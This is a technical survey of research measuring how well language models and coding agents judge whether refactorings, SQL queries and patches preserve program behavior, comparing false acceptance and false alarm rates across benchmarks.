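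Oza and colleagues checked each label by running the contest tests. They kept a safe edit only if the program still passed every test, and a faulty edit only if the program failed at least one. Every faulty edit therefore has a known input on which it fails, but an edit labeled safe could still change behavior on an input the tests don't cover. The benchmark contains 4,800 edited pairs, but all of them come from eight easy contest problems, so it has far less variety than a reader might expect from its size.

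The pairs most like a refactoring review start as two identical copies of a correct program. On these pairs, GPT-4o accepted 19% of the faulty edits, GPT-5-nano 9.5% and GPT-5.1 7%. Their false alarm rates were 3%, 1.5% and 9.5%. The edits are small and the programs are short. One type of faulty edit is easy to spot because it renames a variable in some places but not others. When Oza and colleagues left out the renaming edits, GPT-4o accepted 24.5% of the remaining faulty ones.

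GPT-4o mistook more inequivalent pairs for equivalent ones when asked to reason step by step. Its false acceptance rate rose from 19% to 34.5% on the edited copies and from 23% to 52% on pairs that began as two different correct solutions. False alarms fell slightly in both groups, so overall accuracy fell much less than false acceptances rose. Oza and colleagues read a sample of the explanations and found that the model often described the intended algorithm correctly but missed the effect of the faulty edit. They also report lower accuracy with step-by-step prompts for GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.1, with equivalent and inequivalent pairs weighted equally.

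GPT-5.1 had more trouble recognizing that two different solutions were equivalent, and rejected about 46% of these pairs even before any edits. Some rejections may be defensible, because the prompt asks whether the programs give identical outputs "for any input" but omits the contest problem. Two accepted solutions can easily differ on an input the problem rules out, such as an empty list. EquiBench avoids this by including the problem description in the prompt.

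### Database queries and the more dangerous error

Models showed the opposite tendency on SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Two SQL queries are equivalent if they return the same result on every possible database. For example, `COUNT(*)` is not equivalent to `COUNT(manager)`, because the first counts every row in a table and the second skips rows where the manager is missing. They return the same count only when no row is missing a manager.

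In *Exploring the Use of LLMs for SQL Equivalence Checking*, Singh and Bedathur (2024) tested several models with different prompts. The models did best when the prompt included a logical plan, a step-by-step outline of how the database would carry out the query. Accuracy reached nearly 100% on equivalent pairs but at most 70% on inequivalent ones, so the models wrongly accepted at least 30% of the inequivalent pairs. Singh and Bedathur still consider the models useful because existing SQL checkers handle only a small part of the language.

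The balance between the two errors varies widely across the benchmarks:

| Pairs | Model | False acceptances | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EquiBench, assembly | o3-mini | 0.5% | 30.5% |
| EquiBench, GPU programs | o3-mini | 9.5% | 72.5% |
| PolyHuman, C++ | o4-mini | 17% | 17% |
| CETBench, edited copies | GPT-4o | 19% | 3% |
| CETBench, edited copies | GPT-5.1 | 7% | 9.5% |
| CETBench, different solutions with edits | GPT-5.1 | 7.4% | 45.2% |
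| SQL queries | Best reported result | About 30% | Close to 0% |

Two hypothetical models that both score 85% on a balanced benchmark show how this affects safety. The permissive model accepts every equivalent pair but catches only 70% of the inequivalent ones, as in the SQL results. The strict model catches every inequivalent pair but accepts only 70% of the equivalent ones. Each model then judges 1,000 refactorings, of which 26% change behavior, the pooled rate in Dristi and Dwyer's fuzzing experiment.

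The permissive model accepts 78 faulty changes, which are 9.5% of everything it accepts. The strict model accepts none but wrongly rejects 222 sound changes. Because most of the refactorings are sound, the permissive model has the higher overall accuracy, 92% against 78%. A team choosing between them by that measure would therefore pick the model that accepts faulty changes.

The strict model's errors are also easier to discover, because developers can investigate a false alarm and find that the change was sound. They have no reason to investigate a false acceptance until something breaks.

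### Why one benchmark looks solved and another hard

Program length is the most obvious difference between the benchmarks, but it doesn't explain the scores on its own. SeqCoBench programs average about 8 lines, while EquiBench's GPU programs average 437. Within EquiBench, however, o3-mini did equally well on assembly programs of 14 lines and contest solutions of 82. Sun and colleagues found that length had no significant effect on o4-mini's PolyHuman verdicts once they accounted for factors such as problem difficulty and whether the programs were equivalent.

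The kind of change matters more. Consistent renaming, which leaves a program's structure intact, was the easiest change in EquiBench. Recognizing a new algorithm or a rearranged GPU computation requires working out what each program does. Models can also learn to recognize particular kinds of edit. After Oza and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on CETBench pairs from contest problems outside the test set, it caught 82.7% of faulty edits in otherwise identical copies, up from 30.5%. The training and test pairs used the same seven types of edit, so the result doesn't show that the model would catch other types.

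The effect of the programming language is hard to isolate because each language in EquiBench comes with its own kind of change, typical program length and definition of equivalence. The GPU pairs may be hard because models have seen less CUDA than Python, because the compiler rearranges so much of the code, or because the programs are long. Some Python scores may also be inflated because the models had seen the programs before. CETBench and PolyHuman both draw on CodeContests, a public collection of contest solutions that Sun and colleagues think was probably in the training data of the models they tested.

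Reasoning before answering clearly improves accuracy, at least for models trained to do it. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than DeepSeek-V3, which is built on the same base, in all six EquiBench categories and by 8.5 points overall. The three best models were all reasoning models, although an early one from Alibaba, QwQ-32B-Preview, scored only 60.3%. Differences in how much models reason might also explain why, in CETBench, the small GPT-5-nano recognized 71% of the unedited pairs of different solutions and GPT-5.1 only 54%.

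In EquiBench, SeqCoBench and CETBench, the models had to judge each pair by reading the code, without running it. A coding agent could run both programs, and for many of the inequivalent pairs, one well-chosen input would expose the difference.

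## Can models recognize real refactoring bugs?

Most of the benchmark pairs described so far come from compilers, contest sites and automatic edits, and few look like a refactoring that went wrong. Bug reports about refactoring tools are closer to what a reviewer sees. Editors such as Eclipse and IntelliJ IDEA refactor code with hand-written rules instead of language models. When a rule is faulty, users report the code before and after the change, which gives researchers realistic test cases.

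### Bugs in conventional refactoring tools

In *An Empirical Study of Refactoring Engine Bugs*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) collected 518 bugs that developers had fixed in Eclipse, IntelliJ IDEA and NetBeans. Of these, 242 produced code that did not compile, 106 caused a crash, and 66 produced code that compiled but behaved differently from the original. Refactorings that extract, inline or move code accounted for 61% of the bugs. About 97% of the bugs appeared with the tools' default settings.

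The Push Down Method bug in Eclipse mentioned earlier, in which the word `super` ends up referring to a different parent class, is typical of the silent kind. The original program has three classes:

```java
class A { public int k() { return 10; } }
class B extends A {
    public int k() { return 20; }
    public int m() { return super.k(); }   // A's k, so 10
}
class C extends B { }
```

Eclipse moves `m` from `B` down into `C` without changing a character of it:

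```java
class B extends A { public int k() { return 20; } }
class C extends B {
    public int m() { return super.k(); }   // B's k, so 20
}
```

Before the move, `new C().m()` returns 10. Afterwards it returns 20.

Wang and colleagues use another Eclipse bug, in the Make Static refactoring, as their main example. The original method creates a second counter object holding 15 and prints its value. Eclipse redirected the call to the first object, which holds 5, and gave no warning.

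Refactoring engines are mature, but researchers still find new bugs in them. Wang and colleagues found 130 in the latest versions by retrying known bugs. In *Cross-Refactoring-Type Test Program Migration for Refactoring Engines*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues used a language model to turn old bug reports into test programs for other refactorings. They found 85 more bugs, and vendors have confirmed 30 of them.

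### Small models in early 2025

The first tests of language models on real refactoring bugs used small models. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Small Language Models in Detecting Refactoring Bugs*, Gheyi, Ribeiro and Oliveira (2025) collected 70 faulty refactorings in Java and Python. Of these, 51 caused compilation or runtime errors and 19 silently changed behavior. They showed each model the code before and after refactoring and asked whether the new version compiled and behaved the same. They counted a warning as correct only if the model also explained the fault correctly.

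Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft that runs on a laptop, found 50 of the 70 bugs (71.4%), and OpenAI's o1-mini found 49. Mistral 7B found two. On the Push Down Method bug, Mistral 7B gave the original program's output as 20, and Google's Gemma 2 9B accepted the change.

The best reported score, 84.3% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high, is the share of bugs that either it or o1-mini found. The researchers tested o3-mini-high only on the bugs that o1-mini had missed, then added the bugs it found to o1-mini's total. o3-mini-high might have missed some of the bugs that o1-mini caught, so its own score could be lower.

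The explanation rule lowered Phi-4's score substantially. The model flagged another 15 faulty refactorings but gave the wrong reason, and it would have scored 93% on its verdicts alone. A warning with the wrong reason still prompts a developer to look at the change, but they may search for a fault that isn't there and then dismiss the warning.

### The 2026 Java benchmark

Gheyi and colleagues ran a larger test in April 2026 with 226 bugs from Wang and colleagues' collection. In 185 of them the refactored code doesn't compile, and in 41 it compiles but behaves differently. The researchers rebuilt each case as a program of 3 to 28 lines. They compiled every version and, for each of the 41 behavior changes, wrote a short test that passes on the original program and fails on the refactored one. The labels are therefore much more reliable than those of most benchmarks.

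Each model had to choose one of three verdicts: the refactoring is correct, the new program doesn't compile, or its behavior has changed. A claimed behavior change counted only if the model also wrote a test that gave different results on the two versions. The researchers ran every such test, so a model couldn't get credit for a guess. For the Push Down Method bug, GPT-5.4's test creates a `C` object and checks that `m()` returns 10.

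This table shows the share of bugs each model classified correctly on its first run. It also includes two conventional tools. SafeRefactor generates tests for the methods that both versions share.

| | All 226 bugs | 185 compilation errors | 41 behavior changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.6% | 100% | 97.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B (open) | 96.5% | 96.2% | 97.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.7% | 95.1% | 92.7% |
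| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 94.1% | 92.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (open) | 80.5% | 77.8% | 92.7% |
| Phi-4 (open) | 27.9% | 30.8% | 14.6% |
| Java compiler | – | 100% | – |
| SafeRefactor | 97.8% | 97.3% | 100% |

GPT-5.4 ran with its reasoning switched off, so 93.8% may not be the best it can do. The differences in the last column are small, since 92.7% is 38 of the 41 bugs and 97.6% is 40. With so few cases, a score of 38 is compatible with a true rate from 81% to 97%.

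Phi-4 found 79% of the behavior changes in the 2025 test and 15% in the 2026 test, which shows how much a score depends on a test's rules. The two tests contain different bugs, but the 2026 test also required a strict answer format and working test code, and some of Phi-4's answers were too malformed to read.

The models may also have seen these bugs before, since the reports are public and the oldest date from 2005. When Gheyi and colleagues added comments, unused variables and other content that doesn't affect behavior to the original programs, the overall scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-20B changed by less than half a percentage point. But they acknowledge that a model that remembered a bug would probably still recognize it after these additions. Gemini's near-perfect score could therefore be partly due to memory.

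### What the 93.8% measures

Every refactoring in the benchmark is faulty, so accuracy here is the same as recall. A model that labeled every refactoring unsafe would always be right about safety. The separating test guards against this for behavior changes, but nothing does for compilation errors. A program that always printed "does not compile" would score 82%, slightly more than GPT-OSS-20B.

Compilation errors also make up most of the benchmark, and the Java compiler identifies all 185 with certainty, so finding them doesn't require a language model. SafeRefactor caught all 41 behavior changes and missed only five bugs overall, all because it depends on an old version of Java. But according to Wang and colleagues, tools based on SafeRefactor can't catch the Make Static bug because they test only methods that exist in the same form before and after the refactoring.

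In another respect, 93.8% makes GPT-5.4 look worse than it was. Gheyi and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-20B five times on every bug, for 1,130 verdicts each, and sorted the answers that they had marked wrong:

| Why the answer counted as wrong | GPT-5.4 | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| It accepted the faulty refactoring | 26 | 124 |
| It confused a compilation error with a behavior change | 34 | 105 |
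| It warned of a behavior change, but its test failed to show one | 6 | 15 |
| Total | 66 | 244 |

Only the first row contains false acceptances, which make up 2.3% of GPT-5.4's verdicts and 11% of GPT-OSS-20B's. In the other two rows, the model still warned that something was wrong. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's false acceptances were programs that don't compile. GPT-OSS-20B accepted about 4% of the behavior changes and GPT-5.4 about 5%, so the smaller model did no worse on the bugs that a compiler can't catch.

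To measure false alarms, Gheyi and colleagues used a separate set of 50 correct refactorings of small generated programs. GPT-OSS-20B wrongly rejected seven of them, and GPT-5.4, this time with its reasoning switched on, rejected two. Both times, GPT-5.4 wrote a test that used reflection, a Java feature that lets a program inspect its own fields by name. Almost any renamed or moved field looks different through reflection, but the researchers' definition of behavior doesn't include such differences.

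Fifty cases are too few to predict how useful the warnings would be in practice. Two false alarms in 50 are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 13%. If 1,000 refactorings had passed a test suite and 7% were still faulty, as in the earlier estimate from Dristi and Dwyer's experiment, a model that catches 93% of the faults would flag 65 faulty changes and between 9 and 121 sound ones. Between 35% and 88% of its warnings would then be correct.

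A better test would mix sound and faulty refactorings from real projects. *SemaDiff* (2026) introduces such a set of 183 commits from Java projects, labeling 95 as preserving behavior and 88 as changing it. The near-even split is weak evidence of how often refactorings fail, because developers often combine a refactoring with other changes in one commit.

### Asking the same model again

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a different verdict each time. Over five runs, Gheyi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was either always right or always wrong on 92.5% of the bugs. For GPT-OSS-20B the figure was 64.2%. In numbers of bugs:

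| Over five runs | GPT-5.4 | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 203 | 129 |
| Sometimes right | 17 | 81 |
| Wrong every time | 6 | 16 |

GPT-OSS-20B got about four in five bugs right on a typical run, but it got only 57% of the bugs right in all of its runs. A developer who asks it once can't tell whether it would give the same answer again.

GPT-5.4's level of agreement may be normal for a strong model. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a different kind of task, in which a model judged whether coding agents had reported their work honestly. Given identical input eight times, the model gave the same verdict every time in 91.1% of 774 cases.

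Taking the majority of five answers helped GPT-OSS-20B somewhat, raising its score from an average of 78.4% to 81.9%. GPT-5.4 rose only from 94.2% to 94.7%. One of GPT-5.4's six persistent misses shows how confident a repeated error can look. The original code is:

```java
Integer n = flag ? 1 : 2;
n.byteValue();
```

NetBeans applied Inline Variable, which replaces a variable with its value:

```java
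(flag ? 1 : 2).byteValue();   // does not compile
```

In Java, the plain numbers 1 and 2 have no methods. The original code works because storing the number in an `Integer` variable wraps it in an object, which has methods. In all five runs, GPT-5.4 answered that the refactored code was fine, incorrectly explaining that Java would wrap the number there too. GPT-OSS-20B, the weaker model overall, answered correctly all five times.

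Five of the six bugs that GPT-5.4 persistently missed cause compilation errors, so a compiler would catch them. The sixth, a Rename Method bug, changes the program's behavior, and GPT-5.4 accepted it every time.

Setting GPT-5.4's "temperature" to zero, which turns off randomness to make answers more consistent, made its verdicts much worse. Its score on compilation errors barely changed, but it identified only 24 of the 41 behavior changes instead of 38. It accepted 15 of the 41 as correct refactorings, a false acceptance rate of 37%. This was a single run, and Gheyi and colleagues don't explain the drop. Still, a team can't assume a model will keep its published accuracy when its settings change.

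GPT-OSS-20B was also sensitive to temperature. Its score on behavior changes ranged from 78% to 93% across eleven settings, with no steady trend. The main experiment used a temperature of 0.5, which had the highest overall score on these same bugs, and the first run was the best of the five. The 80.5% is therefore slightly high, and the average of 78.4% is a fairer figure.

### Refactorings of a Python library

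Python is a harder test because no compiler catches mistakes such as a missing name before the program runs. Oliveira, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Bugs in the Shadows*, used a Python refactoring tool called Rope to try 1,152 refactorings of TextBlob, a text-analysis library. They then ran a type checker, which looks for misused values without running the code, and found 29 bugs. In one, Rope renamed the method `__lt__` to `compare`. Python calls `__lt__` whenever a program uses the `<` sign, so comparisons stopped working.

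The follow-up, *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (Oliveira, Ribeiro and Gheyi, 2026), kept 217 of these refactorings. Rope had completed all of them, and the earlier study had reported no problem with them. Unlike the Java benchmark, this set contained sound refactorings as well as faulty ones, and many of the easy errors had already been filtered out.

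The models received only a diff, the list of added and removed lines with a little of the surrounding code. A Python developer with ten years of experience judged from the same diffs that 64 of the refactorings changed behavior. Of these, 52 were Inline Method, which replaces calls to a method with the method's contents and then deletes the method.

One such bug involves TextBlob's `WordList` class, a list that converts each string added to it into a `Word` object. Rope inlined the class's `extend` method, which adds several items at once, and deleted it. But `WordList` inherits from Python's built-in list, which has its own `extend`. Programs that call `extend` on a `WordList` now run the built-in version, which adds plain strings without converting them and raises no error.

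Oliveira and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B about each diff three times and took the majority answer. They report a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.91 and an accuracy of 0.84. These figures imply that the model caught about 58 of the 64 behavior changes and flagged about 29 of the 153 refactorings that the expert considered sound, a false alarm rate of 19%. Always answering "safe" would have given an accuracy of 0.71.

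The model gave the same answer in all three runs for 78% of the diffs. A single run was right about 80% of the time, and the majority vote of the three runs was right 84% of the time, a larger improvement than in the Java test.

One of its misses was an Extract Method refactoring:

```python
class TSV(DelimitedFormat):
    delimiter = extracted_method()   # was "\t"

def extracted_method():
    return "\t"
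```

Python runs a class body as soon as it reaches the class definition. `extracted_method` doesn't exist yet, so the program stops with an error when it loads this file. Both versions contain the same value, and the fault is visible only in the order of the lines.

The 64 behavior changes came from only 13 distinct bugs, because Rope repeated the same mistakes in many places. A model that recognizes one common mistake can therefore get many cases right, so the recall of 0.91 reflects a narrower range of bugs than 64 distinct ones would.

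Oliveira and colleagues reported all 13 bugs to Rope's developers and count 12 as accepted. A maintainer reclassified the other report as a request for an improvement, explaining that Rope doesn't support inlining that particular method. The researchers count a report as accepted if it kept its bug label and no maintainer rejected it, which is a loose standard. They credit the bugs to their model-based technique, but the expert also contributed, since by their own description they formed the 13 groups from changes the expert had labeled. A separate manual analysis had also found three of the bugs.

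Even so, these were real faults in a real tool, and the earlier checks had missed them. A small open model running on an ordinary computer flagged most of the affected changes.

### Why GPT-5.2 Thinking flagged almost everything

Oliveira and colleagues also ran GPT-5.2 Thinking, a much stronger model, once on each of the 217 diffs, and it flagged 197. The table compares both models with the expert, using the approximate counts derived above for GPT-OSS-20B.

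| | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and the expert agreed | 58 | 64 |
| Accepted, but the expert saw a behavior change | 6 | 0 |
| Flagged, but the expert saw no behavior change | 29 | 133 |
| Accepted, and the expert agreed | 124 | 20 |

GPT-5.2 Thinking caught every fault the expert found, including the `TSV` fault. But by the expert's standard, only 32% of its warnings were correct, compared with 29% if it had flagged all 217 diffs. A reviewer using it as a filter could have skipped only 20 diffs.

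Whether the 133 disagreements are mistakes depends on what counts as behavior. Oliveira and colleagues read the explanations and found that the model often worried about code outside the diff, such as other programs that use TextBlob. They give examples but not a count for each kind of worry, and the examples differ a lot in merit:

- Rope deleted the method `WordList.upper()`. The expert called this safe because the diff showed no code that used the method. GPT-5.2 Thinking objected that any program calling it would now crash. TextBlob is a library, and other people's programs may well call `upper()`, so this is a reasonable warning. GPT-OSS-20B raised the same objection, and it counts as one of that model's 29 false alarms.
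- Rope moved one expression into a new method named `extracted_method`. GPT-5.2 Thinking objected that a subclass, meaning a class built on this one, could define a method with the same name and so change the result. That is true of Python, but an existing subclass would have to use that exact name already. By this standard, hardly any extracted method is safe.
- Rope added a new function to a file. GPT-5.2 Thinking objected that a program listing the file's contents would now see one more name. This is also true, and it would rule out every refactoring that adds a function.

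About 35% of the model's 197 explanations described a risk rather than a definite change, with wording such as "can change behavior". The prompt allowed only yes or no, which left no option for cases that depended on code the model wasn't shown.

The prompt also told the model to use only the diff and to assume that unseen code was unchanged. A warning based on an imagined subclass goes against the spirit of those instructions. But the prompt defined behavior to include "externally visible state", which arguably covers a new function name. The expert's labels aren't a firm standard either, because they come from one person who saw no more of the project than the model did. Determining how many of the 133 warnings were right would require checking each case against all of TextBlob and the programs that use it.

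The Java rule, which requires a test for every claimed behavior change, would have removed some of the vaguest warnings but not settled the argument. Anyone can write a test with a subclass that defines `extracted_method` and get different results on the two versions. Like GPT-5.4's tests that used reflection, it would prove only that a difference exists. The person asking for the verdict has to decide in advance whether such a difference matters.

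A smaller experiment suggests that the form of the question matters a lot. Gheyi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the diffs of 44 refactorings that they had made in large Java projects. They told it to compare only public methods present in both versions, and they allowed "unknown" as an answer. It flagged 2 of the 44, accepted 24 and answered "unknown" for 18. The two experiments used different models, languages and refactoring tools, so their results aren't directly comparable. But many of the 18 "unknown" answers arose because the diff didn't show what other code used the changed code, which also led GPT-5.2 Thinking to flag changes.

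## Does access to the whole codebase make a model's verdict more reliable?

A coding agent can look up the code that a diff leaves out, but it has to realize what it needs to read.

A bug in Django, a web framework written in Python, shows how this can go wrong. Django formatted two-digit years incorrectly for dates before the year 1000, and coding agents wrote two different fixes:

```python
# Patch 1
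def y(self):
    return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]

# Patch 2
def y(self):
    return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)
```

Python's built-in `format` would turn the year 476 into "0476", whose last two characters are "76". Patch 2 divides the year by 100, takes the remainder, and also gets "76". Ugare and Chandra gave an agent only a simple prompt, and it concluded that the patches were equivalent.

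The two patches aren't equivalent, because `dateformat.py`, the file they both change, defines its own `format` function at line 340. Python looks for a name in the current file before it checks the built-in functions, so Patch 1 calls Django's `format` instead of the built-in one. Django's version expects a date and reads the "d" in "04d" as the day of the month. Patch 1 passes it a plain number, which has no day, so the call raises an `AttributeError`.

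The agent could have opened that file at any time, but it found the second `format` only when the prompt required it to trace what each patch does.

### A template for the agent's reasoning

Ugare and Chandra of Meta published their experiments in March 2026. Their agent can search and read a repository for up to 100 steps. It can run small scripts of its own to check how Python behaves, but it can't run the repository's code or tests, or search the commit history for the answer.

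The standard prompt asks for a verdict and an explanation. The alternative, which they call semi-formal reasoning, gives the agent a template to fill in:

1. Premises: what each patch changes and what the tests check.
2. Traces: whether each relevant test passes with each patch, following the code step by step.
3. Counterexample: a test that gives different results, or a reason why no such test exists.
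4. Conclusion: whether the patches are equivalent, based on the traces.

The result is laid out like a proof but written mostly in English, and no program checks its steps the way a proof checker would for a full formal proof.

They first tested the template on the 170 difficult patch pairs mentioned earlier. The pairs come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues with tests for each fix. In the equivalent pairs, both patches pass all the tests. In the inequivalent pairs, the patches look similar but only one passes. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The error counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

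| | Standard prompt | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 78.2% | 88.8% |
| Accuracy on equivalent pairs | 78.0% | 93.0% |
| Accuracy on inequivalent pairs | 78.6% | 82.9% |
| False alarms | 22 of 100 | 7 of 100 |
| False acceptances | 15 of 70 | 12 of 70 |
| Average number of steps | 10.1 | 28.2 |

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. False acceptances fell by only three, which could easily be chance. This is good evidence that the template helps an agent recognize harmless differences, but weak evidence that it helps the agent catch more faults. The agent also took 2.8 times as many steps.

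In another Django case, one patch left out a change to the code that handles user sessions. With the template, the agent did find session tests that would fail as a result. It had missed them with the standard prompt.

### More code or better instructions?

The second experiment helps separate the effect of seeing more code from the effect of the template. Ugare and Chandra took 200 patches written by one coding agent, half of which passed the tests, and asked whether each was equivalent to the developers' own fix. They tried four setups:

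| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One call with the issue and both patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| One call that also includes the changed files in full | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Agent with the repository, standard prompt | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Agent with the repository, template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

Simply measuring how similar the two patches' text is gave 73%, using the cutoff that worked best on these same 200 patches.

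Letting the agent explore the repository raised Opus 4.5's accuracy by one percentage point over a single call, or two patches out of 200. The template added another six points. For Sonnet 4.5, exploration added 4.5 points and the template added seven.

The effects of the template and codebase access aren't completely separate. The template roughly doubled the number of steps, so the agent probably read more code as well. No single-call test used the template, so it is unclear how much it would help a model that can't look anything up.

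Ugare and Chandra did test single calls and agents, each with and without the template, on a different task: finding the lines responsible for a bug in a Java project. An attempt succeeded if the model's first five guesses covered every part of the fix. The template raised the success rate from 55.6% to 63.9% for single calls and from 60.5% to 72.1% for agents. The gap between single calls and agents doesn't isolate the effect of codebase access, because the single calls already included all the relevant code and, judging by the percentages, covered 36 bugs while the agent runs covered 43. In a larger sample of 90 bugs, the template raised Opus 4.5's success rate from 43.3% to 47.8% but slightly lowered Sonnet 4.5's, from 31.1% to 30.0%. The template's benefit therefore depends on the model and the task.

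Reading the repository also helped only a little in *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small model to compare a patch with a reference fix without running either. The model writes questions about the repository, such as whether other code could break, and sub-agents answer them by reading files. The model then scores the patch.

Zeng and colleagues measured how often a correct patch gets a higher score than an incorrect one, where guessing would give 50%. The model reached 78.3% with no questions, 81.0% with four, and slightly less than that with six or eight. Reading the repository can still matter a lot for a particular patch. One correct fix to the plotting library Matplotlib looked quite different from the reference fix, and an older model that doesn't inspect the repository scored it 0.035 out of 1. The new system confirmed that the fix covered both axes of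 a plot and scored it 0.996.

### The errors that remain

With the template, Opus 4.5 still misjudged 14 of the 200 patches. Ugare and Chandra found three main causes:

- The agent assumed what a function did without tracing it, despite the instructions.
- The agent guessed what an outside library did from the names of its functions, because the library's source code wasn't available.
- The agent noticed a real difference but wrongly decided that it wouldn't affect the tests.

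More code would directly fix only the second problem. The number of false acceptances among the 14 errors is not reported, so the false acceptance rate could be anywhere from 0% to 14%.

A detailed trace can also make a wrong answer look convincing. In a separate test on questions about code, the agent had to decide whether a program needed a check for a missing directory. It traced five functions, found a case where the directory could be missing, and concluded that the check was necessary. It had overlooked another part of the program that already handled that case.

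### What agreement on tests leaves out

All of these patch results use equivalence modulo tests, so two patches count as equivalent if they share an untested fault or differ only in behavior that no test checks. In the Django example, Patch 1 crashes for every date, not just those before the year 1000, but the two patches would still have counted as equivalent if no test had called `y`.

In line with this definition, the template's instructions limit the agent's analysis to edge cases that existing tests exercise. That makes sense for predicting test results, but someone reviewing a refactoring needs to know about the other cases too.

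If the tests can run, they give the answer directly, so a model's prediction is useful mainly when running them is impractical or impossible. Zeng and colleagues point out that many private and older codebases lack a working test environment, and that building one for each repository takes a lot of engineering work. Companies that train coding agents also need to judge very large numbers of patches.

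Predicting test results can't reveal faults in refactorings that have already passed their tests. Even a perfect predictor would accept these refactorings, including the roughly one in five faulty rewrites that passed the existing tests in Dristi and Dwyer's experiment. To find those faults, an agent would have to look for differences in behavior that the tests miss, and these experiments don't measure how well agents do that.

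### Judging a patch without a reference

In the 200-patch experiment, the agent also had a correct fix to compare each patch with. Models do much worse when they have to judge a patch without such a fix.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, gave three models only the repository's name, the issue and a patch, and asked whether the patch resolved the issue. The patches came from 35 coding agents working on 250 SWE-bench Verified issues. These are the median error rates across the 35 agents:

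| | Failing patches accepted | Passing patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% |

Li also found that the models accepted failing patches more often when they came from stronger coding agents. On the same issues, the false acceptance rate was 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. A rate measured on an older agent's patches may therefore underestimate the rate for its successor's patches. Some of the failing patches may be acceptable, since tests can reject a valid solution.

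A refactoring is easier to judge in one respect, because the old code shows what the new code is supposed to do. In that sense, judging a refactoring is more like comparing two patches than judging a single patch.

### Turning the agent's claims into logic

The template makes an agent write down its evidence, but the agent can still write something false. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, tried to check the reasoning automatically. One of their examples swaps the two halves of a loop condition in C++:

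```cpp
for (i = start; str[i] != 0 && i < len; i++)   // before
for (i = start; i < len && str[i] != 0; i++)   // after
```

Here `len` is the length of the text in `str`. If `start` is greater than `len`, the first version reads memory beyond the end of the text before it checks the position, while the second version checks first and stops. The agent called the two versions equivalent because it considered only loops that start inside the text.

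In Sistla and colleagues' system, an agent first reads the code and explains its verdict. A model then translates the relevant code into simple facts, such as "this value flows to that variable" or "this line runs only if that condition is true". The facts are written in Datalog, a language for deriving conclusions from facts and rules. An ordinary program then applies fixed rules to check whether the facts imply equivalence. In the loop example, the facts show that different conditions control the two versions, so the program rejects the agent's verdict.

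They tested the system on 20 pairs using Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most came from questions that developers had asked in code reviews. The published results imply these totals:

| | Agent alone | Datalog check |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent pairs accepted | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Inequivalent pairs accepted | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Six of the agent's twelve "equivalent" verdicts were wrong, and the check caught all six. It missed the agent's other two errors, which were equivalent pairs the agent had called different, and it rejected three pairs that the agent had correctly called equivalent. In one of those three, a programmer had replaced a `switch` statement with an equivalent series of `if` statements, and the facts weren't precise enough to show that the two versions matched.

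The check is strict partly because it treats functions with different names as different functions. This exposed the agent's mistaken assumption that `has_value()` and `IsEmpty()` were exact opposites. The first reads a stored flag, and the second checks whether a message takes up zero bytes, so a message that exists but has no content could satisfy both. When the researchers showed the agent both definitions, it still called the two versions of the code equivalent. The same rule would probably also cause false alarms for many ordinary refactorings, such as renaming a function.

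The sample is small, and Sistla and colleagues chose 15 of the 20 pairs because their set of facts could fully describe them. The method also doesn't check whether the facts match the code, so if the model records a false fact, the program can reach a wrong conclusion through valid logic.

### Rules for when a verdict is allowed

*Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) takes a different approach, called AGINT. The model chooses what to investigate, but an ordinary program stores the model's findings and checks whether they are enough to give a verdict.

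For each test it examines, the agent must cite a file and line, confirm that the test exists, and record whether the test will pass. If it records any failure, the program won't let it accept the patch. To accept, the agent must also recheck the result it is least sure of and account for the tests it didn't trace. These steps make accepting harder than rejecting, which helps because models tend to accept too readily.

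He and colleagues tested this on 128 patches from SWE-bench-Live and 200 from DeepSWE, two benchmarks built from repositories newer than the models' training data. Half the patches in each set passed their tests. The agents could read the repository and the tests but couldn't run anything, and they had no reference fix. The comparison included a plain agent and one using Ugare and Chandra's template. For Claude Opus 4.8, the published scores imply roughly these error rates:

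| | SWE-bench-Live: failing patches missed | SWE-bench-Live: passing patches rejected | DeepSWE: failing patches missed | DeepSWE: passing patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 55% | 6% | 60% | 9% |
| Template | 56% | 6% | 57% | 5% |
| AGINT | 45% | 14% | 53% | 5% |

Even with access to the whole repository, a strong model missed about half of the failing patches. The template had added six points to Opus 4.5's accuracy on the 200 patches, but it changed Opus 4.8's accuracy from 69.5% to 68.8% on SWE-bench-Live and from 65.5% to 69.0% on DeepSWE. The lack of a reference fix probably explains much of the drop from 93%, although the newer repositories and harder tasks may also contribute.

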